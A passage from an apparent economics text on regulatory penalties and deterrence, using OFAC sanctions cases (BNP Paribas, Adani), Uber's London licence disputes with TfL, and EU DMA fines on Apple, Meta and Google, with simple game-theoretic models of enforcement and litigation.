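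Early argues that larger penalties give firms that discover their own violations more reason to report them, which frees OFAC to pursue deliberate violators. But OFAC halves the base penalty for a firm that reports itself, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*. A firm that weighs only expected money will therefore report only if it sees a more than 50% chance of otherwise paying the full penalty, however large that penalty is. For larger penalties to encourage disclosure, firms must dislike risk or OFAC must offer more than the standard discount. OFAC often offers more, and it sometimes accepts better compliance procedures instead of a fine.

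### BNP Paribas and the dollar

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.97bn and plead guilty to conspiring to violate US sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion*, the bank moved more than $8.8bn through the US financial system between 2004 and 2012 for sanctioned clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. When American banks blocked some Cuban payments in 2006, BNP removed the references to Cuba and resent the money as a lump sum. For Sudanese clients it used a chain of "satellite banks" that concealed both the clients and BNP itself.

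American law applied to a French bank's dealings with Sudan because the payments were in dollars. When two foreign companies trade in dollars, their banks usually settle the payment through accounts at banks in the United States, a step called clearing. An international bank that loses access to clearing must pay a competitor to clear its payments or risk losing clients who need dollars. This gives American officials power over even banks with few American customers.

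Prosecutors set the forfeiture at $8.83bn, NZ Herald reported, to match the transactions they had identified as criminal, and added a $140m fine. If BNP had earned 1% on the payments, it would have gained about $88m, so a 1% chance of losing $9bn should have been enough to deter it. Yet it continued for eight years, even after its own lawyers told it the conduct was illegal.

Timing may be part of the explanation. BNP processed about $6.4bn of the payments, nearly three-quarters of the total, for Sudanese clients between July 2006 and June 2007. OFAC did not impose the first of its enormous fines, on Credit Suisse, until 2009. A bank looking at the record in 2006 would have seen mostly small penalties, and the prosecutor Preet Bharara said that BNP had "banked on never being held to account". But BNP kept processing payments for Iranian clients into 2012, nearly two years after it had begun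 an internal investigation and promised to cooperate. Credit Suisse had already been fined by then, so a large fine on one bank did not reliably deter another.

Coffee's distinction between a company and its managers may explain some of this. Staff who handled the Sudanese and Cuban business benefited from keeping those clients, while the penalty fell mainly on the bank. In 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues in Geneva that the satellite banks were a way around the American embargo, but the payments continued. The settlement partly corrected this mismatch by requiring 13 employees to leave, including the chief operating officer.

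New York's Department of Financial Services could have revoked the licence of BNP's New York branch, the penalty that mattered most to the bank's future. DW reported that BNP kept the licence on condition that it suspend some of its dollar clearing for a year. The suspension applied mainly to oil, gas and commodity finance in certain offices. It began on 1 January 2015, six months after the settlement, which gave clients time to prepare. Money Laundering Bulletin's *BNP Paribas pays $8.9bn, senior staff exit over US sanctions breaches* adds that BNP also lost the right to clear dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years.

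BNP Paribas (2014) told investors that another bank would clear the affected payments during 2015 and that it expected no material impact on the clients concerned. It kept its planned dividend, and its capital ratio stayed at about 10%. The rating agency Fitch expected no lasting damage to the business, according to Banker & Tradesman's *U.S. Imposes Record Fine on BNP in Sanctions Warning to Banks*.

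K was so small because more than 140,000 of BNP's 180,000 or so employees worked in Europe, American authorities received the money BNP paid, and clients could clear their dollars elsewhere. The main harm to Washington was probably diplomatic, since BNP was one of France's most important companies. Closing the New York branch overnight would have been riskier, because a sudden failure to settle payments can spread to other banks. Officials could therefore credibly threaten to suspend part of the clearing, much as the EPA could credibly threaten to keep a car out of California. They could also threaten to revoke the licence, which was less certain to happen but far more frightening.

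It also helped that BNP had to settle with six authorities, among them OFAC, the Federal Reserve, federal prosecutors and Manhattan's district attorney. *Regulator Benjamin Lawsky Is the Man Banks Fear Most* (Browning 2014) describes how the bank underestimated Lawsky, the head of New York's financial regulator, whose agency could not bring criminal charges. Lawsky worked for a state, so the president could not tell him to drop the case. If each of the six authorities independently had an even chance of relenting, all six would relent in only one case in 64. Real authorities talk to each other and share political pressures, so the protection is weaker in practice, but a bank that needs several of them to relent still faces a higher p than a bank with one regulator to persuade. Having several enforcers can therefore supply some of the independence that OFAC lacks.

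Private lawsuits have since added to the bank's losses. Three Sudanese nationals who had become American citizens argued that BNP's services helped finance the regime that mistreated them, and a jury awarded them $20.75m, according to Peters & Peters, a law firm. BNP Paribas has appealed and maintains that its operations complied with European and Swiss law. In May 2026 the Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting its legal arguments. The American government had collected nearly $9bn from the bank over the same business, but it could not itself call off a case brought by private citizens.

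### When banks drop lawful customers

Very large penalties can also make banks refuse lawful business, which is known as over-compliance. Banks do this because they cannot be sure which of their customers are breaking the rules.

Suppose a bank earns $20,000 a year from a small trading company in the Gulf. There is a one in 2,000 chance that the company is a front for an Iranian seller, in which case the bank would lose $10m in penalties. The expected loss is $5,000, so the bank keeps the account. If the penalty rises to $50m, the expected loss is $25,000 and the bank closes the account. It does the same to every similar customer, so 1,999 honest companies lose their accounts for each front. Checking customers more closely would help, but the bank would lose money on any check that costs more than the $20,000 a year it earns from the account.

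The bank takes too much care because it bears the whole penalty for a mistake and none of the harm to the customers it turns away. This is the reverse of Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which a firm takes too little care. OFAC does not bear the harm to those customers either, and refusals that hurt the target's economy may even suit its purposes. They become a problem for the sanctioning government later, when it wants to reward a concession by lifting sanctions. If banks still stay away, the target gains little by giving in, and the next target has less reason to do so.

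BNP's settlement extended the American rules beyond dollar payments. The bank had to end all business with sanctioned entities in any currency, even though trade with Cuba was legal in France, as Cuba Standard's *French bank accepts harsh U.S. conditions, pulls out of Cuba* notes. Other banks that took this as a warning would have avoided Cuba altogether. But the settlement required BNP to withdraw, so its withdrawal does not show how many banks chose to do more than they had to.

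OFAC's guidance also encourages caution. In a case against the Indian conglomerate Adani Enterprises, OFAC (2026) warned importers that a seller's documents and assurances may not be enough to establish where gas comes from. It named Oman, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates as places where traders are known to disguise Iranian fuel. An importer of genuine Omani gas must now either pay for ship tracking and further investigation or buy gas elsewhere.

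The Treasury has tried to make compliance easier. In July 2026 OFAC removed 84 parties from its sanctions list, and it has also updated the identifying details of others, according to Willkie's *OFAC removes 84 parties from sanctions list as part of modernization initiative* (2026). Better details should help a bank distinguish a person under sanctions from a customer with a similar name, but they won't help it detect a customer whose hidden owner is under sanctions.

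### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

OFAC still brings few cases. It took 17 actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to the law firm Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. Penalties rose from about $49m in 2024 to more than $265m in 2025, but one case accounted for 81% of the 2025 total. In that case, OFAC imposed the maximum penalty on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed money for a Russian oligarch under sanctions. The case is a clear exception to the pattern of leniency towards American firms, though GVA's collapse would do little harm to the national economy.

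Adani's settlement in May 2026 exceeded OFAC's total for all of 2025. Between November 2023 and June 2025, the company bought Iranian gas from a Dubai trader that claimed it came from Oman and Iraq. American banks processed 32 payments for the gas, worth $192m. OFAC found that Adani had recklessly ignored warnings, such as suspiciously low prices and a certificate naming a port that lacked the equipment to load such cargo, but did not accuse it of knowing the gas was Iranian. The legal maximum was $384m, twice the value of the payments, and Adani paid $275m after cooperating extensively.

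If the gas was 10% cheaper than the market price, Adani saved about $21m, and a chance of detection above 8% should have deterred it. The gas business brought in less than 1.5% of the company's revenue. A unit that small can incur a penalty far out of proportion to its profits, so head office has good reason to supervise it closely.

Penalties in less serious cases are much lower. In October 2026 Bank of America agreed to pay $11.66m for 475 apparent violations, or about $24,600 each, according to Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026). The violations included payments through blocked banks and delays in updating watchlists, and the bank had not reported most of them itself. The broker TradeStation, which had reported its own violations, agreed to pay $1.11m for 481 of them, or about $2,300 each, under OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026).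 At the maximum of $377,700 or more per violation, it could have owed over $180m. The two cases differ in other ways, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure the reward for disclosure, but it suggests that a firm that reports an honest mistake can expect its penalty to be cut by far more than the standard half.

The authorities don't always agree on what counts as voluntary disclosure. In October 2026, the technology company Extreme Networks settled over exports to a Russian missile manufacturer. OFAC treated the company's report as voluntary, but the Justice Department decided that it came too late because a news outlet was about to publish the story (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2026). A firm that cannot predict whether it will get credit for disclosing has less reason to come forward.

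The Treasury has also returned to the threat that made BNP settle. In August 2026 it began a campaign against Iran and warned that anyone who helped the country launder money or evade sanctions would lose access to the US financial system. Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) reports that four days later the Treasury proposed to bar Banque Misr UAE from holding accounts at American banks. The threat is easier to believe against a minor foreign bank than against one of the world's largest, because few Americans would notice if the Treasury cut off a minor one. In BNP's case, officials imposed only a partial suspension.

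To raise p, the chance that a violation is caught, the Treasury also offers informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects. A penalty the size of Adani's would earn an informant between $27.5m and $82.5m, a strong incentive for an employee who knows where a cargo came from.

All these penalties depend on firms using dollars or having some other link to the United States. Adani bought 35 cargoes of Iranian gas, but OFAC counted only 32 as violations. It left out the other three because Adani either never completed the payment or paid entirely in UAE dirhams, without an American bank. A heavier penalty on dollar payments makes firms more careful about whom they pay in dollars, but it also gives determined violators more reason to avoid dollars.

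## Uber and its London operating licence

Anyone who takes bookings for minicabs in London needs an operator's licence from Transport for London (TfL). Minicabs, legally called private hire vehicles, must be booked in advance, while black cabs can also pick people up on the street. Uber's drivers count as minicab drivers, so the company could lose its whole London business if TfL refused to renew one licence.

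The maximum fine for taking bookings without a licence is £2,500 under the *Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998*. Refusing the licence is a much heavier penalty. Uber London Limited's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), its written case for a court, put its London drivers at about 48,000 and its passengers at just under 3.6 million in one twelve-week period. Without a licence, Uber would lose all of that trade, so L is very large. But drivers would also lose work, at least until they found another operator, and passengers would have fewer rides to choose from. K is large too, as it was when the US government could have shut down the car industry.

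### Two refusals and two appeals

TfL must license an applicant that it considers a "fit and proper person". A licence lasts five years unless TfL chooses a shorter term. Uber has received a full five-year licence only once, in 2012.

| Date | Decision | Length of licence |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | TfL grants a licence | 5 years |
| May 2017 | TfL grants a licence while it investigates | 4 months |
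| September 2017 | TfL refuses to renew | None |
| June 2018 | A court allows Uber's appeal | 15 months |
| September 2019 | TfL grants a licence while it seeks more information | 2 months |
| November 2019 | TfL refuses to renew | None |
| September 2020 | A court allows Uber's appeal | 18 months |
| March 2022 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |
| September 2024 | TfL grants a licence | 30 months |

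Transport for London's (TfL's) *Licensing decision on Uber London Limited* lists four objections from 2017: how Uber reported serious crimes, how its drivers obtained medical certificates, how they obtained criminal record checks, and how Uber explained Greyball, software that could block officials from seeing the whole app. TfL also believed Uber had misled it in 2014 about how the company accepted bookings.

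Uber first responded with a public campaign, and almost a million people signed its petition. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, replied that TfL had made the decision independently (*Mayor responds to Uber petition*, 2017). By the time of the appeal, Uber had dropped the campaign and told the court that the refusal was justified. It had changed its senior managers, appointed three outside directors and introduced a policy for reporting its own breaches to TfL. It had also given its London subsidiary the right to contact regulators without the parent company's approval. The changes for passengers and drivers included 24-hour telephone support and limits on working hours, according to ITPro's *Uber granted a 15-month licence to operate in London*.

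Uber asked for only an 18-month licence, then reduced its request to 15 months. The Chief Magistrate, Emma Arbuthnot, agreed to 15 because Uber's changes were so recent that Transport for London (TfL) needed time to test them. TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* describes some of the conditions, which required Uber to produce an independently verified report on its compliance every six months and give 28 days' notice before changing how it operated.

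A group of black cab drivers challenged the ruling, arguing that Arbuthnot had given a trial licence to a company that might become fit later. The High Court judges Burnett and Supperstone (2019) rejected that argument in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court*. They explained that a magistrate cannot grant a provisional licence, but that Arbuthnot had found Uber already fit. The word "probationary" meant only that Uber would have trouble renewing its licence if it resumed its past conduct.

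Uber did have serious failures during those 15 months. A flaw in the app let people put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and pick up passengers under those drivers' names. According to Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Uber London Limited v Transport for London* (2020), 24 people did this on 14,788 trips between August 2018 and January 2019. Transport for London's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) reports that all these trips were uninsured and that TfL had already revoked one of the drivers' licences. Consultants hired by TfL also found Uber's control of software changes below the standard they expected. TfL concluded that similar failures might happen again and refused the licence a second time.

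Ten months later, the judge in the second appeal, Tanweer Ikram, found that Uber had corrected the main problems. Its recorded breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020. Some of that fall was probably due to the first Covid lockdown, which coincided with the later quarter and greatly reduced travel. Better evidence came from PA Consulting, which reviewed the software controls for TfL and found that Uber had closed the major gaps.

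The current licence runs until March 2027, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber secures new TfL London operator's licence until March 2027* (2024), and still carries conditions.

### Working back from the last decision

If TfL had the final say, Uber could expect it to relent, as Congress did with the carmakers, because closing the company (K) would probably hurt TfL more than relenting (R). Uber would then have little reason to reform.

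In London, however, a magistrate makes the final decision. Until then, a company whose renewal TfL has refused can legally keep operating. Uber's cars kept running for almost nine months after its licence expired in September 2017, and for ten months after the second refusal. The delay softens the penalty but makes TfL more willing to impose it, because a refusal doesn't immediately take away anyone's ride or job. Refusing also cost TfL little money. The court ordered Uber to pay TfL's legal costs of £425,000 in 2018, as ITS International's *Uber granted 15-month trial to operate in London* (2018) reports, and £374,770 in 2020.

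TfL can also take the harsher step of revoking a licence with immediate effect when public safety requires it, and the company must then stop operating even if it appeals. TfL chose to refuse renewal instead, and so avoided most of K.

The magistrate considers the application afresh and asks whether the company is fit on the day of the hearing. Passengers' convenience is not part of that test, so a court should feel less pressure from K than a transport authority does. Ikram did mention Uber's 45,000 drivers and three million London passengers, but as a reason for the company to have stronger safeguards. Uber made large changes before each hearing, so nobody knows whether a magistrate would have refused it a licence without them.

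If Uber expects the court to license it when fit and close it when unfit, it needs to be fit by the hearing, but not much sooner. It can save money by running weak checks until TfL refuses the licence, then use the months before the appeal to fix them. Local Government Lawyer's *Uber and the fit and proper person test* reports that in 2020 the court heard unchallenged evidence of serious breaches during the 15-month licence but still licensed Uber, essentially because the company had since fixed the failings behind them.

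The evidence that Uber deliberately waited is weak. It started a programme to eliminate breaches in February 2019, nine months before the second refusal. Ikram found that Uber had mishandled the photograph fraud through confusion and misplaced optimism, and had not tried to conceal it. But Uber's chair conceded that some improvements were reactions to TfL and that the consultants' critical report had sped them up.

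### Why a short licence makes a more credible threat

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm saves £10m a year by checking its drivers badly and would lose £400m if the regulator closed it. Closing the firm would do £100m of harm to the regulator, through disrupted transport and angry voters, while backing down would do £20m of harm to its credibility. If these are its only options, the regulator will back down.

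The firm may still see a 5% risk of closure at each review, perhaps because a fresh scandal or a strict judge could overcome the regulator's reluctance. Its expected loss at a review is then £20m. Under a five-year licence, it would save £50m between reviews by violating the rules, so it does. Under a one-year licence, it would save only £10m, so it complies. Shortening the licence cuts the minimum risk of closure needed for deterrence from 12.5% to 2.5%.

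This argument holds only if each review brings a new risk of closure. If one lenient decision proved that the regulator would never close the firm, the firm would violate the rules from then on, however often it had to reapply. Uber could not be sure it would never be closed, because a different judge heard each appeal.

Short licences also give the regulator a penalty it would be willing to impose. In the example, it could respond to bad checks in the following ways.

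| Response | Cost to the regulator | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Renew for five years | £20m | Nothing |
| Renew for one year, with outside audits | £5m | £15m |
| Close the firm | £100m | £400m |

The regulator prefers the one-year licence, so the threat to grant one is credible. It is also enough to deter the firm, which would rather spend £10m a year on proper checks than lose £15m a year to audits and uncertainty. The firm could refuse to cooperate with the auditors, but if that brought a 5% risk of closure, refusing would cost it £20m on average. Closure therefore has to remain possible, but the regulator can usually rely on a penalty that does the regulator itself much less harm.

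An expiry date also makes it harder for the regulator to avoid a decision. TfL can revoke a five-year licence at any time for good cause, but it has to start the dispute itself. When a licence is about to expire, the company has to apply for a new one, and TfL has to judge whether the company is still fit to hold it.

Very short licences can postpone that judgment. When TfL granted the two-month licence in 2019, Florence Eshalomi, who chaired the London Assembly's transport committee, called it a "non-decision". In the London Assembly's *Uber Licence extension* (2019), she asked what TfL could learn in two months that it had not learned in the previous 15. TfL did need answers to two unresolved questions, and it refused the licence when the two months ended. But frequent renewals take up staff time, and a company that may have to leave the city in a year has less reason to invest there.

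### The enforcement pyramid

Fines that rise with repeat violations eventually fail against a firm that gains enough from breaking the rules. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made such fines part of a longer sequence, drawn as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and finally licence revocation. When the firm improves, the regulator moves back down.

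The pyramid narrows towards the top because the regulator should rarely need the severe penalties. Persuasion costs little and works on firms that are willing to comply. Some of these firms would become less cooperative if the regulator began with punishment. Other firms cooperate at the lower levels because they know that harsher penalties will follow if they don't. Ayres and Braithwaite also warned against leaving an agency with no options between persuasion and closure, since closure is usually too drastic to use and firms know it.

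Critics can object that the pyramid has no credible top sanction when a firm is too useful to close, and that this weakens the sanctions below it. If the regulator won't remove the licence, a firm can ignore the conditions attached to it. A suspension is hardly more believable if it would disrupt the same passengers' journeys. Penalties that courts can collect, such as fines and legal costs, still work, but a company with a very large G may regard them as business expenses.

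TfL's treatment of Uber loosely followed the pyramid. It asked questions for months in 2017, granted a four-month licence and then refused renewal. It later prosecuted Uber for allowing uninsured drivers to carry passengers, and a court convicted the company in 2019. As Uber improved, its licences lengthened from 15 months to 18 and then 30.

Uber seems to have taken the top of the enforcement pyramid, the loss of its licence, seriously. In January 2018 it was still disputing complaints that Arbuthnot considered justified. By June, with the hearing approaching, it accepted them, apologised and asked for a licence with close supervision. A company certain of keeping its licence would have had less reason to do so. Apologising is easy and courts reward it (Ikram called insight into past failings a critical attribute of a fit and proper person), but Uber also reorganised its board and let outsiders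 inspect its work.

TfL was not solely responsible for Uber's changes, however. Uber's parent company had just appointed a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to change how it did business worldwide. The London company had also promised better governance in August 2017, a month before the first refusal, while it was on a four-month licence and under investigation. This gives some support to the idea that measures in the middle of the pyramid can work too.

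The second refusal is harder to interpret. The events of 2018 suggest that Uber feared closure, which should have made it check its app more carefully during the probation. But fear of a penalty cannot prevent every mistake, and the photograph fraud began within about two months of the court's ruling, when many of the new controls were still untested. The enforcement pyramid seems to have made Uber fix its failures faster, without reliably preventing new ones.

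### Growing before the regulator acts

Uber had about 300 drivers in London at the end of 2012, so closing it then would have inconvenienced few people. By early 2018 it had 160 times as many drivers.

Suppose that each additional 1,000 drivers adds £2m to K, while R stays at £20m. The regulator would rather close the firm than back down as long as the firm has fewer than 10,000 drivers. At 50,000 drivers, K is £100m and the threat to close the firm is no longer credible. A firm that expects trouble with the law therefore has a reason to grow past 10,000 drivers as fast as it can, even if it has to sell rides at a loss.

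*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) studies companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. Such companies operate in legal grey areas or break the rules, try to become "too big to ban" before officials respond, and then ask their users for political support. Some treat penalties as a cost of the strategy. The fantasy sports sites DraftKings and FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations and mobilised their users to help secure laws that allowed their businesses (Pollman and Barry, Oxford Law Blogs, 2017).

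Uber used its customers this way in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on its growth. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, according to *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016), an earlier draft of the same article.

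Size and popularity do not always protect a company. The music-sharing service Napster went bankrupt after a court ordered it to stop infringing copyright. Pollman and Barry think the strategy works best for well-funded start-ups with mass appeal that challenge state or local laws and fight in politics instead of in court. Uber's London dispute fits this description, except that the right of appeal moved it from politics to a court. This probably weakened Uber's most effective means of pressure, its public support. Its petition was about 50 times the size of the New York email campaign, but Uber could not use signatures to show a magistrate that it was fit and proper.

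London also differs from cities where Uber started without permission, because TfL licensed it from the beginning. But the licence ran for five years, and K had grown enormously by the first scheduled renewal. An earlier review would have been easier to enforce, although TfL could hardly have known in 2012 which small minicab company would become so large. A regulator could address this by reviewing a firm again whenever it passes a certain size.

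It can also reduce K by making sure customers have alternatives. By 2024, London's private hire drivers could work for Bolt, FreeNow and Addison Lee as well as Uber. If drivers and passengers could switch to these companies within days, closing Uber would do less harm than its size suggests. The rivals might not have enough cars at first, but Uber's drivers would have good reason to join them.

Some scholars defend companies that grow in this way. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that their lawbreaking can create opportunities for democratic feedback, and Pollman and Barry accept that it may improve policy as well as harm the public. A popular service can expose a rule that mainly protects existing businesses. Its popularity is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because passengers can judge the price and the wait but usually can't tell whether a driver has valid insurance.

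Established competitors have more reason than passengers to enforce the rules, but they may act too late. In 2024, about 13,000 black cab drivers and a claimant for two defunct minicab companies sued Uber for around £340m, alleging that it had given TfL misleading information to obtain its 2012 licence, which Uber denied. Cyprus Mail's *Uber wins bid to throw out UK mass lawsuit by black cab drivers* (2026) reports that the High Court dismissed the claims in October 2026 because the six-year time limit had passed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to LBC's *Black cab drivers' case against Uber thrown out in High Court*, the judge thought the drivers had known enough to consult lawyers in 2017.

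TfL has been able to set terms for self-driving cars before many people depend on them. In 2026 it licensed cars using self-driving technology from the British company Wayve to carry Uber passengers, with a trained and licensed driver on board to take over if necessary. Business Motoring's *TfL grants Wayve and Uber Private Hire Vehicle licences* reports that more than 100,000 people had registered their interest in a ride with Uber before the first trip.

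## European fines on large technology platforms

A firm that a regulator rules against may still escape the penalty. It can appeal, lobby for a weaker rule or ask its own government to intervene, and it has reason to spend more on these efforts when it has more to lose. The European Union has met this kind of resistance when fining American technology companies, which are among the richest in the world. The US government has threatened tariffs on their behalf.

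The EU has used two laws against large technology platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DMA governs "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, search engines and similar services other businesses need to reach customers. Apple, Meta and Google have had to comply with it since March 2024. The DSA sets rules on illegal content, advertising and transparency for online platforms. Under both laws, the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates the largest companies and decides on fines, which the companies can challenge in the EU's courts. Both laws, like the EU's AI Act, tie the maximum fine to a company's worldwide annual turnover, so the maximum rises as the company grows.

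| Company | Date | Law | Fine | Share of turnover | Legal maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | April 2025 | DMA | €500m | 0.14% | 10% |
| Meta | April 2025 | DMA | €200m | 0.13% | 10% |
| X | December 2025 | DSA | €120m | Not public | 6% |
| Google | July 2026 | DMA | €890m | 0.22% | 10% |

Apple's percentage comes from the European Commission's decision against it, *Case DMA.100109* (2025), and Meta's comes from a law firm's commentary, Macfarlanes' *Brussels vs Big Tech*. An EU official gave the figure for Google, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine sparks fresh trade row*. The Commission could have fined Apple about €36bn, about seventy times the fine it imposed.

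### The fine and the daily penalty

The DMA requires Apple to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store and send them there free of charge. Meta must let users choose a service that uses less of their personal data (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). The Commission found that neither company had complied.

The only public estimate of Apple's gain (G) is rough. Cartel Damage Claims' *Commission Finds Apple in Violation of DMA* (2025) calculates that developers would have kept €20m to €133m more a month if they could have avoided Apple's commissions. Cartel Damage Claims brings damages claims, so it has an interest in a high figure. Apple's gain may have been larger than the estimate, which subtracts customer discounts and the cost of processing payments. It may also have been smaller, because the DMA would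 still have let Apple charge developers something for finding them new customers.

Over the 13 months that the decision covers, the range is €260m to €1.7bn. The €500m fine is nearly twice the lower figure and less than a third of the higher one. If Apple gained more than about €38m a month, its total gain exceeded the fine.

The decision also ordered Apple to comply within 60 days or risk further daily penalties. These could reach 5% of daily turnover, or about €50m a day, China Daily reported. A month of delay could cost Apple €1.5bn, more than 11 times the top estimate of what developers were losing. If that estimate is also what Apple gained, a 9% chance of paying that €1.5bn should have been enough to deter it. Apple changed its App Store terms in June 2025 but complained that the Commission had forced confusing rules on it.

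Meta took longer to change its conduct. In July 2025 the Commission warned the company that its paid, ad-free option still needed work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). In December the Commission announced that Meta would offer European users a version with less personalised advertising from January 2026. Both companies changed their conduct when daily penalties were the next step, which suggests that the threat of these penalties mattered more than the original fines.

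Both companies nevertheless appealed in July 2025, as Agence Europe's *Apple and Meta appeal their fines to Court of Justice of EU* reports.

### A contest between firm and regulator

Economists often model such disputes as a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose the firm spends x on lawyers, experts and lobbying, the regulator spends y, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The firm then wins with probability x/(x + y). Winning is worth V_F to the firm, which is the fine it avoids plus whatever it can go on earning from the violation. It is worth V_R to the regulator. The firm chooses x to maximise

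V_F × x/(x + y) − x,

and the regulator chooses y to maximise

V_R × y/(x + y) − y.

Each side keeps spending until another euro raises its expected winnings by exactly one euro. Differentiating the two expressions gives

V_F × y/(x + y)² = 1 and V_R × x/(x + y)² = 1.

Since both left-hand sides equal 1, V_F × y = V_R × x. The two sides therefore spend in proportion to what they have at stake, and the firm wins with probability

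V_F/(V_F + V_R).

Substituting back gives the firm's spending as V_F² × V_R/(V_F + V_R)² and the regulator's as V_F × V_R²/(V_F + V_R)². With V_F = 100 and V_R = 10, the firm spends 8.26, the regulator spends 0.83, and the firm wins 91% of the time. The regulator has no reason to match the firm, because spending 8.26 would give it an even chance of winning something worth 10, an expected gain of only 5.

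This limits what larger fines can achieve. In the table, the regulator's stake is 10 and the firm can lose only the fine.

| Fine (L) | Regulator's chance of winning | Expected fine | Firm's spending on the dispute | Total expected cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 9% | 9.1 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 9.8 | 19.7 |

Raising the fine from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2.3 to the firm's expected cost, because the firm fights harder and the regulator wins less often. The expected cost stays below 20, twice the regulator's stake, however large the fine, so a firm that gains 25 from a violation will commit it. But if the regulator's stake doubles to 20, the firm's expected cost from a fine of 100 is 30.6, which is enough to deter it.

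The Commission's fines go into the EU budget and reduce member states' contributions. France's Europe minister described one Google fine as a new revenue stream, according to Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a partisan column that cites the remark as evidence of bad faith. If member states value the money, larger fines also raise the regulator's stake and the limit in the table.

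The model leaves out the merits of the case, which could be included by giving the regulator's spending extra weight when its evidence is strong. If each euro the regulator spends counts as much as ten of the firm's, the firm's chance of winning falls from 91% to 50%. The model also leaves out judges. Because they are supposed to decide on the law and the facts, extra spending may achieve little once both sides have competent lawyers.

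In practice, legislators usually set a regulator's budget. A small budget weakens the regulator further, but a large one can commit it to spending more than it would choose to. A regulator that valued winning at 10 would never choose to spend 25, but if the law gave it 25 to spend, the firm's best response would be to spend 25 as well, and the firm would win only half the time. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes a larger budget easier to sustain by charging the biggest platforms an annual fee for their supervision.

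### Glaeser and Shleifer on subverting enforcement

In the contest model, a larger fine adds little deterrence but never reduces it. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (2003), the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer gave a reason why a larger fine might reduce deterrence. They argued that the United States moved much of its control of business from private lawsuits to regulators between 1887 and 1917 because large companies had become able to subvert the courts, by bribery or by legal means such as political influence and better lawyers. A firm pays for subversion only when it costs less than the penalty, so heavier penalties make more firms willing to pay for it.

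Becker's case for rare detection and very large fines is weaker when firms can spend money to escape penalties. Suppose a firm faces either a 10% chance of a €100m fine or a 50% chance of a €20m fine, and once caught it can escape any fine by spending €30m. It will spend the money to escape the €100m fine, which cuts its expected loss from €10m to €3m. It will pay the €20m fine, so its expected loss there remains €10m. A firm that stands to gain €5m from breaking the rules will therefore comply only when facing the smaller, more likely fine.

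A larger fine can increase violations if the firm can buy protection once and use it repeatedly. Suppose a company could gain €3m from one violation and €12m from another, and could avoid all penalties by spending €10m on lobbying. If the expected penalty is €5m per violation, the company commits only the larger one and keeps €7m, because lobbying and committing both violations would leave it €5m. If the expected penalty rises to €11m, the larger violation alone would leave only €1m, so the company lobbies and commits both.

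Keeping a penalty moderate reduces a firm's resistance only if the penalty is a large part of what the firm stands to lose. Suppose a disputed practice earns €50m a month and winning in court would let the firm keep it for five years. With a €500m fine, the firm has €3.5bn at stake, of which €3bn comes from the practice, so halving the fine lowers the total by only 7%. This may be why Apple and Meta appealed against fines that were tiny compared with their turnover.

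An appeal to an independent court isn't subversion in the ordinary sense, because the firm may be right. Asking a foreign government to threaten the regulator is closer to subversion, because the threat works just as well if the firm is wrong.

### What appeals have achieved

Google's record in court is worse than the 91% in the example. In 2018 the European Commission fined it €4.34bn for requiring phone makers to pre-install its search engine and browser. Two rounds of appeals, which ended in July 2026, reduced the fine by only 5%, to €4.125bn (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, 2026). Google also lost its challenge to a €2.42bn fine for favouring its own shopping service, but in 2024 it persuaded a court to annul a €1.49bn fine over search advertising. The three fines came to €8.25bn, and the courts removed about a fifth of that. Three cases are a small sample, but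 they suggest that judges and evidence limit what a rich company can achieve in court by spending money.

Litigation still takes years, but an appeal to the EU's courts normally does not suspend the penalty. Uber, by contrast, could keep operating in London until its appeals ended. The delay would help Google greatly if an appeal did suspend the penalty. The decision against Apple required it to pay the fine provisionally or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed. In July 2026 the General Court, the EU's lower court, also dismissed Apple's challenge to its gatekeeper status, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

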